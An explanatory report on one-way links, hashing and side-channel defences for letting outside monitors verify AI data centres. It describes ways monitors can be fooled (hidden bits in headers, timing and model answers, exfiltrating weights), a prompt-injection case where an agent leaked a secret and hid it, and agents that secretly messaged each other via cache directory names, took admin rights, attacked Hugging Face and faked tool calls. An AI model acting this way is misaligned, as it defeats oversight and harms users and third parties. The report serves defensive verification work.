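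A foreign monitor's government has no general duty to accept a Dutch EAL7 certificate at its full level. Countries in the worldwide Common Criteria arrangement recognise each other's certificates only up to EAL2 in most cases, and a European arrangement recognises levels above EAL4 only in certain technical fields. Fox Crypto also sponsored the evaluation of its own product, which is normal under the scheme but may not satisfy a suspicious government.

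Governments use these levels in their own rules. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the security manual that New Zealand's signals intelligence agency writes for the government, sets diode requirements for each pair of networks. If the more secret network is rated Restricted, a diode evaluated at EAL2 or against a standard profile is enough. If it is rated Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, a government agency must use a "high assurance" diode, even when the other network has the same rating. For networks that hold information for New Zealanders only, a diode leading to a foreign network must also reach at least EAL4.

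An AI company doesn't have to follow this manual, but the last rule covers a situation similar to that of an operator with a foreign monitor. The $70 diode hasn't been evaluated and would fail all of these requirements, however well it worked. GCSB also advises agencies to monitor how much data crosses a diode, since a sudden change may indicate an attack.

### Who can inspect the link

The operator has the most to lose from a hidden path back, but the monitor also has a reason to inspect the link. If somebody later sabotages the AI system, the monitor will want to show that it could not have been responsible. Both sides therefore benefit from a link that each can check without relying on the other's experts.

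It is difficult to check that a chip contains no path back. Suppose a chip has a hidden function that starts when it receives one particular sequence of 64 bits. An inspector who tried a billion sequences a second could need 585 years to find it. Taking the chip apart and photographing its circuits might reveal the function sooner, but would destroy the chip, so the inspector would have to install a different one. They could buy several chips, take apart a random sample and install the rest, which would make tampering risky for the supplier but not impossible.

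Passive parts are much easier to check. Anyone can see whether a fibre is missing. An isolator is sealed, but each side can use its own light source and meter to measure how much light gets through in each direction. A good design therefore relies on these parts for the guarantee as much as possible. If no light from the monitor can reach the AI system's end, a hidden function in the converter's chip has nothing to receive over the fibre. The chip could still contain a radio, so the operator can't ignore it entirely.

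Jones and Bowersox took this idea further in their diode for voting machines. In presenting the design, they list election observers, officials and losing candidates as the people who should be able to understand it. Losing candidates have the strongest motive to look for a flaw, and an operator and a monitor from rival countries would have a similar motive.

The device has fewer than 20 simple components, no chips, and a circuit board that fits in a mint tin. Two red LEDs send the data, and phototransistors, which are light-sensitive switches, receive it. All the wiring is on one side of the board, so an observer can compare the wiring with the published drawing. The documentation explains the necessary electronics.

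The design's inventors wanted to use a type of photocell that looks nothing like an LED, so that observers could see at a glance which side of the link received data. Those photocells were too slow. The phototransistors that replaced them come in the same packages as LEDs, so an observer can't tell a phototransistor from an LED by eye and has to test the parts or trust the label.

The finished device ran reliably at 9,600 bit/s under indoor lighting, fast enough to send 24 timestamped fingerprints a second. It could carry a small set of fingerprints that the operator and the monitor had agreed on, but was too slow for the 6.4 Mbit/s feed from 10,000 chips.

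Jones and Bowersox also suggest splitting the device in two and mounting the halves on opposite sides of a window, such as the one that often separates a counting room from its observers. No wire or fibre would then connect the halves, and other observers could read the same signal with their own receivers. A data centre could do the same with a small pane between the AI system's room and the monitor's. It would need to keep the rest of the wall opaque and the AI system's indicator lights out of view, because a window also provides the line of sight that Kühnapfel and colleagues needed for their laser.

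## Whether the monitor can believe what it reads

A one-way link protects the AI system from the monitor, but it doesn't ensure that the telemetry is true, complete or current. Suppose an operator is secretly training a model on one of its ten racks. The operator's software could report that the rack is idle, omit the rack, or resend readings from before the training began. The link would deliver any of these reports as reliably as an accurate one.

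Software read-only access has the same gap, because the operator's programs also answer the monitor's queries. But a monitor with an account can request the same figure from two machines, or open a log that the operator didn't expect it to read, so an operator that wants to deceive it has to keep all the possible answers consistent. With a one-way feed, the operator knows in advance which data the monitor will receive and has to falsify only that data.

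### Where to capture the data

The simplest feed is a report written by the operator's software. It costs little and can describe things no outside device could measure, such as the purpose of a job. It is also the easiest to falsify, because anyone who controls the computer that writes the report can change it.

A sensor that signs its own readings removes most of that software from the path. Tech Briefs' *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device* describes a product that does this for voltages, temperature probes and digital signals. It runs on small processors with no operating system, which leaves less software to attack. The operator can still make an accurate sensor's readings misleading by changing what it measures, for example by powering a hidden rack through a cable that bypasses the meter.

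With a tap, the operator's software can't send one thing over the wire and report another to the monitor, but the monitor needs a tap on every path it wants to check. nacicankaya says that several taps along the same path make it easier to notice traffic taking an unexpected route. A tap also doesn't show what the traffic means, and if the traffic is encrypted, the monitor can't read the copy without the keys.

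| Point of capture | Who could falsify the data there | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Report by the operator's software | The operator's staff, an intruder, or an AI system that controls the computer | Anything the software leaves out |
| Reading signed at the sensor | Anyone who has the sensor's key or can change what it measures | Equipment that has no sensor |
| Tap on the wire | Anyone who can reprogram the tap, or who controls the computers sending the traffic | Traffic that goes around the tap, and work that sends nothing over the wire |

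### Signatures, timestamps and hash chains

The device computes a digital signature from a record and a secret key, and the monitor checks it with the matching public key. If anyone changes a single digit of the record, the check fails. A valid signature therefore shows that the record came from a device with the right key and that nobody altered it on the way. It is no evidence that the record is true, because a rigged device can also sign false readings.

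A timestamp inside the signed record helps the monitor reject old data, as long as the operator can't reset the clock. On a two-way connection, the monitor could also send a random number and require the device to include it in the next reading, but a one-way link rules this out. The device can partly make up for this by including public information that nobody could have predicted, such as the day's closing share prices. The monitor then knows that the device signed the record after the markets closed and before the record arrived. The reading could still be old if the operator can play a recorded signal into the device.

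A hash chain makes it hard to edit the past. The operator computes each hash from the new record together with the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ is record number *i* and H is the function that produces the hash. Suppose the operator keeps 1,000 records and the monitor holds only the last hash, *h*₁₀₀₀. If the operator later edits record 400, the hash of that record changes, and so does every hash after it. The edited records no longer lead to the hash that the monitor holds. The monitor has to receive hashes regularly for this to work, because an operator that still had the whole chain to itself could edit record 400 and recompute the rest.

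The chain doesn't help if the operator falsified a record before hashing it or never entered it. The monitor can detect this only by comparing the records with something else.

### A precedent from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors normally rely on measurements that are fully independent of the plant's operator, according to the project paper *Enhanced Data Authentication System*. This isn't always practical. Cranes and weighing scales, for example, have no room for a second instrument (Thomas 2016, *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context*). Sandia National Laboratories and the European Commission developed the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS) for such cases. It is a small box that copies data from the plant's own instrument and sends the copy to the inspectors.

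Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues describe what each side needed in *Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. The operator wanted its signal to continue unaffected even if the box lost power, and to be able to bypass the box at any time. The inspectors wanted a complete, byte-for-byte copy that nobody could alter or read in transit.

The operator's wires run straight through the box. A receiver picks up their signal through resistors, and an isolator passes it to a small computer but lets nothing back. The computer timestamps, signs and encrypts the data, then sends it to the inspectors. Because the one-way barrier is between the instrument and the computer in the box, the box can use an ordinary two-way connection to the inspectors. In a laboratory test, the developers tried to send data from the box onto the operator's line, and none arrived.

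From March to November 2015, the developers ran two of these boxes at the Westinghouse Springfields nuclear fuel plant in the UK, at a portal where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride enter and leave. One copied data from a barcode scanner and the other from a scale. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues (2017), in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, report that the boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weight events, all of which matched the operator's records. The operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

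This is good evidence that inspectors can copy an instrument's data accurately without disturbing it. But the researchers compared the copies with the operator's own records, so this doesn't show that the method catches cheating. If someone had put the wrong barcode on a cylinder, the copy and the operator's records would have contained the same false number.

The scale sent weights continuously to a control terminal, but the developers connected the box on the far side of that terminal, where a weight appeared only when the plant's system requested one. Staff who moved a cylinder without requesting a weight would have left no record on that line. The operator and the project team had agreed on this location.

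Two feeds are harder to falsify than one because they have to agree. Inspectors can compare the weights as the same barcodes reappear over several months, and work out which cylinders are inside the plant and roughly how much material it is processing. A data centre's monitor could similarly compare power use, chip activity and outgoing traffic.

The two sides' requirements can conflict. A box that is only allowed to receive data can't request that the instrument resend a garbled character, so a P in a barcode could in theory become a Q. The developers did not see this in several months of tests, but Thomas and colleagues expected that inspectors and operators would have to negotiate how to handle such errors.

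The trial also exposed faults that would matter in a data centre. Hymel and Thomas (2016), in *EDAS Technology and Commercialization*, report that the clock reset whenever the box lost power. The box also couldn't detect when somebody unplugged the operator's cable or sent data over its spare wires, and the signing keys needed a case that would reveal tampering. The next version had a backup battery for the clock, detected both problems with the cable, and could destroy its key about 50 microseconds after sensing an attempt to open the box. By their figures, the parts for each box cost roughly $370.

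Thomas presents EDAS as a supplement to independent instruments, not a replacement for them. He also notes that inspectors must determine separately what the copied bytes mean.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial in an AI data centre, but *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design. Its Secure Gateway Device would hash all the traffic between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The monitor would receive only the hashes, but could later pick some of them and require the operator to produce the traffic behind them. (Cankaya also wrote the study of network taps published under the name nacicankaya.)

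The device would sit at the cluster's boundary, just after the point where the operator's gateway decrypts incoming traffic. Every link to the outside has to pass through such a device. If the traffic is still encrypted at that point, the device hashes the encrypted version, and the operator has to keep the keys for later checks.

The device first cleans the packet headers, the labels that network equipment uses to deliver data. The sender can choose some header values, so an operator could use them to hide a message. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a port number from a range of about 28,000, so each new connection could carry almost 15 hidden bits. A later check would not reveal the message because the hashes cover only the contents of packets. The device therefore sets padding to zero and replaces the sender's choices with random numbers. It keeps a table of the original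 values so that replies still reach the right program.

If either side chose the random numbers alone, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's equipment picks a number and commits to it, for example by handing over a hash of it. Both sides reveal their numbers only after both have committed. The device then combines the two numbers bit by bit using XOR. If the operator's number is 0110 and the monitor's is 1100, the result is 1010. Neither side can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chose randomly.

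Timing can carry hidden messages too, so the device holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. An operator with many open connections could also signal through the order in which it mixes their packets, so Cankaya and colleagues would fix that order and the number of packets per connection.

Next, a processor that the monitor trusts hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends the hash down a dedicated fibre. The operator has good reason to distrust this processor, because it handles confidential data and is connected to the monitor. A passive splitter in the fibre gives the operator a copy of everything the monitor receives. The operator recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic and can detect anything extra or incorrect.

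The hashes also pass through equipment that the operator controls, which resends them on a new schedule to remove any signal in their timing. Because this equipment could alter the hashes, a second splitter returns a copy of the equipment's output to the monitor's processor, which checks that the hashes are unchanged. Each side can therefore check the other's chips instead of trusting them.

Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which builds on this design, leaves timestamps out of the feed because their last digits could hide a message. Instead, the operator and the monitor each record when a hash arrives. Cankaya also asks whether the taps should sign running summaries of all their hashes, using a branching variant of the hash chain. This would make it harder for the operator to drop a hash on its way to the monitor and pass it off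 as an ordinary lost packet.

The two sides have to agree on how many packets go into each hash. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second, and assume as a worst case that each token is sent in its own packet. At one 32-byte hash per packet, the feed would need 51 Gbit/s, far more than the $70 diode can carry. Hashing 1,000 packets at a time would reduce that to 51 Mbit/s.

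Larger groups also protect customers' data. If a packet contained one token and little else that varied, the monitor could hash each of the roughly 200,000 possible tokens and see which one matched. But with larger groups, the operator has to produce more traffic for each hash the monitor challenges, and somebody has to check it.

The operator also has to store the traffic, which in the worst case comes to about 1,260 petabytes a year. Storing that much takes €22.5 million of hard drives, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

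To challenge a record, the monitor names a hash. The operator finds the traffic that produced the hash and sends that traffic to a separate set of auditing computers. These hash the traffic again and, if the hashes match, rerun the model on the recorded inputs to check whether it produces the recorded outputs. The monitor learns the result without seeing the traffic. After enough successful challenges, the monitor can be fairly confident that the chips were busy with the declared work and had little time for anything else.

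### How many records to check

The monitor doesn't need to check every record. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records are false. One random challenge misses them with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent challenges all miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 0.1% of the records are false and the monitor makes 3,200 challenges, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200). That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 challenges work as well for a huge cluster as for a small one.

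But if a huge cluster produces 200 million tokens a second, 0.1% of its output is about 17 billion tokens a day. The monitor needs ten times as many challenges to have the same chance of catching an operator that falsifies a tenth as much. It can spread these challenges over time, because operators keep their records and the hashes don't expire. A monitor that made 3,200 challenges a month would make 38,400 in a year, enough for a 98% chance of catching an operator that had falsified 0.01% of its records throughout.

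Random challenges are a poor way to find rare events. If one record in a billion contained a forbidden answer, 3,200 challenges would have about a three-in-a-million chance of finding one. Random challenges are suited to detecting violations that need a great deal of computing, such as training a large model.

The formula also assumes that the operator hands over the hashes before learning which ones the monitor will pick, and that checking a false record always exposes it. If checking exposed only half of the false records examined, the 96% would fall to about 80%.

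Some checks will fail even though the operator hasn't cheated. In Cankaya's draft, an operator fails a challenge outright if it can't produce the record or the record doesn't match its hash. If the record matches but rerunning the model gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. A monitor that treats every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement, but operators will have little to fear if they can blame every failure on a fault. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate failures.

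### What the design leaves out

The Secure Gateway Device is a design that Cankaya and colleagues say still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation ran at about 39 Mbit/s, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre runs at 100 Gbit/s. Other groups have separately built some of the parts, including equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 Gbit/s. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

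The design covers only the tapped links. Somebody else has to make sure that the cluster can't communicate in other ways, such as by radio, through the power line or through changes in temperature. The device doesn't stop a hidden job from running inside the cluster. It makes the results hard to send out, but a job whose result fits in a few bits could still succeed. It also doesn't restrict hidden instructions sent into the cluster, because a customer's prompt can contain almost anything. Finding undeclared data centres and deciding whether declared work breaks the rules are outside the design's scope.

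The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers. Running the same model twice can give slightly different results because of rounding, so the auditing computers have to tolerate small deviations. An operator could use that tolerance to hide data in the answers' wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could get through. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes that the cluster is fully busy and that the operator controls every answer. Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of the leak, and Cankaya and colleagues cite DeepSeek's release of software for this as evidence that it is practical at scale.

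Faked hardware failures would leak far less. An operator could cut off an answer at a chosen token and blame the hardware, which would convey about 13 bits each time. A cluster of that size normally has about 96 hardware failures a day, so faking them at that rate would leak roughly one kilobit a day.

### Sending questions by a separate route

The monitor can't send challenges over the telemetry link, so Cankaya proposes a second one-way link that carries them inward to the auditing computers. This link has a laser only at the monitor's end and a receiver only at the other. Splitters let the operator read each challenge and watch for light travelling the wrong way. The auditing computers are isolated from the AI servers, and they send their verdicts out over another link that the operator can also read.

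The telemetry feed stays one-way, and no challenge reaches the AI system. The monitor can influence only what the operator retrieves from its archive. The operator can refuse, but a refusal would count as a failed challenge. The monitor could also use the same route to request hashes lost in transit, since the operator has its own copies.

This route needs very little bandwidth. If each challenge is an eight-byte record number, 3,200 challenges take up 25.6 kilobytes. The 9,600 bit/s diode that Jones and Bowersox built for voting machines could carry that in about 27 seconds. The monitor could send even less by supplying one random number, which both sides would use to compute the list of records with an agreed formula. An employee could check this number and type it in by hand. To stop the monitor from hiding a message in the number, the two sides could generate it with the coin-flip protocol.

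A slow route doesn't work for tests that depend on a quick answer. As an optional addition, Cankaya suggests filling a server's memory with random data and then asking for parts of it, to check that the server has no room for a hidden job. Some of the data could be stored on another machine instead, and the only sign might be a delay of one or two microseconds. The monitor's device would therefore have to sit close to the server and write directly to its memory. An operator that insists on no write path would have to rule out this test or run it with its own equipment, which the monitor would need some other way to check.

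## Limiting what leaves through the link

The more evidence a monitor receives, the more the operator discloses. An outward one-way link doesn't restrict what leaves, so anyone who controls the sending computer can use the link to send out trade secrets, customers' data or the model's weights. Once data has crossed, the operator can only ask the monitor to delete it and can't check that the monitor has done so.

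The link does make such a theft harder to start. GCSB points out that one-way traffic needs separate paths in and out, so an attacker can't easily use the same connection to break in and to carry data away. An outside thief would need another route to the sending computer, such as a tampered update or a bribed employee, but an AI system that had already taken over that computer wouldn't need one.

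### Which secrets a rate limit protects

The time it takes to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. The table shows this time for a one-terabyte file (8 trillion bits), roughly the size of a large model's weights.

| Speed | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if a thief first compresses it 100 times | Amount sent in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s (the $70 diode's link speed) | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds | 10.8 terabytes |
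| 6.4 Mbit/s (the feed from 10,000 chips) | 14.5 days | 3.5 hours | 69 gigabytes |
| 9,600 bit/s (the voting-machine diode) | 26 years | 3 months | 104 megabytes |
| 1 kbit/s | 250 years | 2.5 years | 10.8 megabytes |

The third column accounts for compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thief willing to repair a model afterwards could shrink its weights by a factor of about 16 in tests on small models, and perhaps 100 on large ones. An operator should consider the compressed size when setting the limit.

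A slow leak gives the operator time to notice. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, add that if a theft takes months or years, the model may be out of date before the thief has all of it. Anthropic limits outbound traffic from its own systems for a similar reason. Model weights are very large, so limiting traffic makes them slower to steal.

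A rate limit protects weights and large datasets, but not small secrets such as passwords, individual customers' records or a written description of a new training method. At 1 kbit/s, a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second to send, and a day's 10.8 megabytes could hold nearly two million words of text. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could decrypt it with a stolen key.

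The rate limit should be in hardware. A program that holds the $70 diode to 1 kbit/s is useless once an intruder controls the sending computer. A slow component in the link, such as the phototransistors in the voting-machine diode, limits the rate no matter who controls the computers. Somebody would have to measure the true maximum rate, because 9,600 bit/s is only the speed at which the voting-machine diode ran reliably.

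A low limit also gives the monitor less detail. The operator could fit the feed from 10,000 chips into about 1 kbit/s by averaging each reading over groups of 1,000 chips and sending the results once a minute. A hidden job on 20 chips would probably be too small to notice in the averages.

### Controlling the content

The operator and the monitor can agree on a fixed message format that sets the length of each message and the range of each field. OpenAI is using a very small format in Private Safety Processing, a system that checks business customers' requests for misuse. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August.

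If such a format had 16 categories and four severities, each alert could carry at most log₂(16 × 4) = 6 bits. An intruder who controlled the checking program could still spell out a message through a series of false alerts, so the format also needs a limit on the number of alerts. An intruder on the sending computer could ignore the format, so a separate filter between that computer and the diode needs to enforce it. The filter can reject an implausible temperature, such as 900 degrees, but it can't detect a false reading that is plausible, such as 61 degrees.

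An intruder can hide data in free fields, which are values that nobody can check. An intruder who controlled only the last bit of every reading in the 10,000-chip feed could send 50 kbit/s, or a terabyte in about five years. Compressing a terabyte of weights 16 times would cut that to about four months. Rounding the readings removes some of these bits. For the rest, Cankaya and colleagues rely on the agreement between the two sides, which would limit how many temperatures, fan speeds and similar readings may leave.

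Transcripts of a model's answers have far more room for hidden data. Rerunning the model to check its answers reduces that room. Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models, reusing the same random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices) so that a hidden message shows up as unlikely choices. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the data an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the maximum. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from one day to over 200. (They assume 1,000 gigabits of traffic a day, but the result fits only if they mean gigabytes.) An operator can avoid most of the risk of hidden data by sending hashes of transcripts instead of the text.

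Releasing packets on a fixed schedule doesn't fully close the timing channel, because the sender can vary how many packets go into each batch. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could convey up to 19 bits per batch on a 100 Gbit/s link with a batch every 10 milliseconds, or about 1.9 kbit/s. Their design therefore also fixes the number of packets. This is easier to do for telemetry than for customer traffic, because the operator can send the same amount of telemetry at the same times every day.

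Story and den Besten recommend padding the stream to a steady rate, though they do so to make transfers more predictable. Padding creates a new free field unless the filter rejects padding that contains anything but zeros. It also defeats the volume check that GCSB recommends, since an intruder could replace padding with stolen data without changing the total.

The operator can keep a copy of everything that leaves, for example with a splitter like the one in the Secure Gateway Device. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi et al., 2026) describes a stricter arrangement called CORDE. Before an AI service can send a user's data to anyone else, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can inspect and nobody can secretly alter. In a test where an AI agent made frequent requests to outside services, CORDE lengthened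 tasks by 0.44%.

CORDE doesn't evaluate the data it records, so it would log a leak but not stop it. A service could also send text that only the recipient can decrypt. Shiina and colleagues assume that a company would avoid this because the record might later embarrass it, but that wouldn't deter a thief. An operator that keeps a copy of its telemetry should therefore make the copy before encryption or hold the decryption keys.

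### Limits inside the cluster

Rate limits can also restrict what AI chips do. Machines training a large model together constantly exchange updates, so they send one another much more data than machines answering customers do. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested whether limiting the data rate between machines could prevent training but still let them answer customers. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, supervised the project.

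They used two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, while answering text requests moved about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes. They then tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the machines work separately and combine their results occasionally, here every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the exchanges still caused bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which set off the alarm.

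This kind of evidence suits a slow monitoring link. The prototype tracked four traffic measurements on each machine. If each measurement took eight bytes and 1,000 machines each sent one set every five minutes, the link would need to carry only about 850 bit/s.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's measurements are easy to fake because they come from software on the operator's own machines. The software sampled traffic every 15 seconds, so an operator could send short bursts of traffic between samples, although a second alarm on the hourly total would catch large bursts. Loading a model also exceeds the limit, so it needs an exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't know how large commercial clusters would behave, or whether reinforcement learning and methods that train only a few of a model's weights would stay under the limit.

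A data-rate limit that prevents training is still far too loose to protect the weights. At 1 megabyte a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take less than 12 days.

### Ways around the link

A slow link achieves little if data can leave faster by radio, sound or power cable. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) reviews research on these side channels and outlines a defence meant to limit leakage to a few kilobits a second, because blocking all of it would cost far more. At 5 kbit/s, leaking the weights of a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would take over three years.

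The estimates rest on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most data a noisy channel can carry:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*),

where *C* is the rate in bits a second, *B* is the range of frequencies in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Metal enclosures and filters reduce *S*, and jammers raise *N*. To hold a channel 1 gigahertz wide to 1 kbit/s, the noise has to be about 62 decibels stronger than the signal, or roughly 1.5 million times. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but one around AI racks would need openings for air, power and cables. MIRI therefore combines a cheaper enclosure with jamming, sensors and surprise inspections.

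Power cables are especially hard to filter because a filter that lets the power through also lets through other low frequencies. MIRI estimates that with filters alone, the 64 cables serving a group of eight racks could carry 640 kbit/s or more in total. It expects that adding noise that the monitor's sensors can subtract would cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

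This analysis comes from three weeks of reading, and nobody has built the system. The price of the power filters is uncertain, and so is the chance that inspectors would find well-hidden equipment. MIRI wants a prototype that experts can try to defeat. The argument also assumes that the operator would lose badly if the monitor caught it cheating even once. A spy who already had the weights might not mind being caught, so protecting secrets may need stricter defences than checking an agreement.

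### Risks at the monitor's end

The format of the feed affects how exposed the monitor's receiving program is to hostile data. Numbers in fixed positions are fairly safe to read, because the program can reject anything of the wrong length or outside the agreed range. Free text is riskier, especially if the monitor uses an AI model to read it.

Shiina and colleagues showed this with an AI agent that knew a user's secret and had instructions not to reveal it. The user asked for a café's opening hours, and the web page that the agent fetched contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. The agent sent it, then gave the user the opening hours without mentioning the disclosure. A monitored AI system could plant similar instructions in its own transcripts. The model that reads them should therefore be able to send only a verdict in a fixed format.

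If the receiving computer is isolated, a thief needs someone at the monitor's office to collect the stolen data. But a hostile program that arrived in the feed could take over a computer connected to the internet and forward the data anywhere, without needing a reply from the data centre. A rate limit would do little to keep such a program out, since a small program can cross even a slow link within minutes.

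The monitor can keep the receiving computer offline and pass only its conclusions to the office, perhaps over a second one-way link, though security updates and urgent alarms would then take more work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that verification without enough restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate it in too few hands. A monitor that stored feeds from several AI companies would create this problem, which is a good reason to delete raw telemetry after checking it.

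### Compared with a read-only account

The operator can cut off either kind of access, but a read-only account gives the operator finer control over what is disclosed. The operator can filter one query and allow the next, and see from its logs what the monitor asked for. With a one-way link, the operator has to guess beforehand what the monitor will need, and may send more than the monitor uses.

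A broad account exposes more data than a diode does if somebody breaks into the monitor. The intruder can use the account to search for valuable records, whereas an intruder at the receiving end of a diode gets only what the operator has already chosen to send. An ordinary connection may also run at full network speed. At 1 Gbit/s, an intruder could copy a terabyte in 2.2 hours, so the operator would have only that long to notice the theft and revoke the account.

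## Choosing between permissions, one-way links and both

A one-way link suits a monitor that knows in advance what it will need to see. If the monitor's questions depend on earlier answers, it needs a way to send them, and the operator has to decide where they enter the system and what they can reach. Most monitoring involves both kinds of work, so a single link will rarely be enough.

### Matching the link to the task

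| Task | Is a one-way link enough? | What the monitor loses without queries | Arrangement that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching counters and logs | Yes | Extra detail when a reading looks odd | One-way link, with a quick written procedure for changing the feed |
| Reading transcripts | Technically, but it discloses a great deal | The chance to ask for related transcripts | Hashes over a one-way link; the text stays on the operator's premises |
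| Testing a model interactively | No | The whole task | An account on a separate server that holds a copy of the model |
| Investigating an incident | No | Follow-up data, interviews and experiments | Supervised work on site, checked against hashes sent earlier |
| Verifying a treaty between rivals | For the telemetry, but not for challenges | Evidence that the records behind the hashes are genuine | One-way link out, plus a separate one-way link in that reaches only the auditing computers |

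One-way links are fast enough to send transcripts, but getting companies to disclose them is difficult. In August 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of OpenAI's AI agents, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million tokens at four bytes each, they would total 26 gigabytes, which the $70 diode could send in about seven minutes. But for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI allowed no more than thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. A company that limits quotations this tightly is unlikely to stream whole transcripts to another organisation's office.

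Interactive testing needs an inward path because the tester has to send prompts. Prompts and answers alone may no longer be enough. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so evaluators who look for deception also need access to the model's internals. An operator can keep this testing away from its main systems by putting a copy of the model on a separate server and wiping the server afterwards. The monitor then needs evidence that the copy matches the model customers use. A one-way feed can help by carrying a fingerprint of the running model, provided the program that computes the fingerprint reports the true one.

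Some tests target the operator's own monitoring. An entry in METR's *Updates* describes how one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An outside monitor who only read that system's alerts would probably not have discovered them.

### An incident that nobody planned for

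METR's August investigation shows why responding to an incident requires more than a feed. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents communicated through a store of software packages by creating directories in its cache and writing their messages in the directory names. An operator and a monitor are unlikely to have agreed in June to include those names in a telemetry feed. A count of new cache entries might have raised suspicion, since the part of the cache that METR examined held about 20 million files and directories, but someone would have had to think of counting them.

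Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days in all. OpenAI had planned for two days, then invited them back twice. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they asked how OpenAI had put the datasets together, it supplied a broader set of 1,196, found by searching for agents that had used the message board. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

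The investigators could not access OpenAI's infrastructure directly, so they depended on its staff for data. They also could not run the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a thorough investigation requires, including running every model involved and searching the training data for similar behaviour. An outward data feed could not let investigators do either.

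A feed could have shown whether the agents had altered the messages, though. By 19 July the agents had obtained administrator rights on the machines that ran the package store, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered them but could not rule it out. If a one-way link had sent out a hash of each entry as it appeared, the investigators could have checked the copy against those hashes, which an agent that later took over the store could not have taken back.

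Hashes would not have exposed every deception. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. A hash would have shown only that the false entry had not been altered since it was hashed.

### What outside evaluators received in late 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first result, which Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi, collects the terms of these agreements, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*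 adds details of the one with Apollo.

| Evaluator | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; code, data, training results and queries to unfinished versions of models | Agreed claims, models and periods; only staff whom OpenAI authorises |
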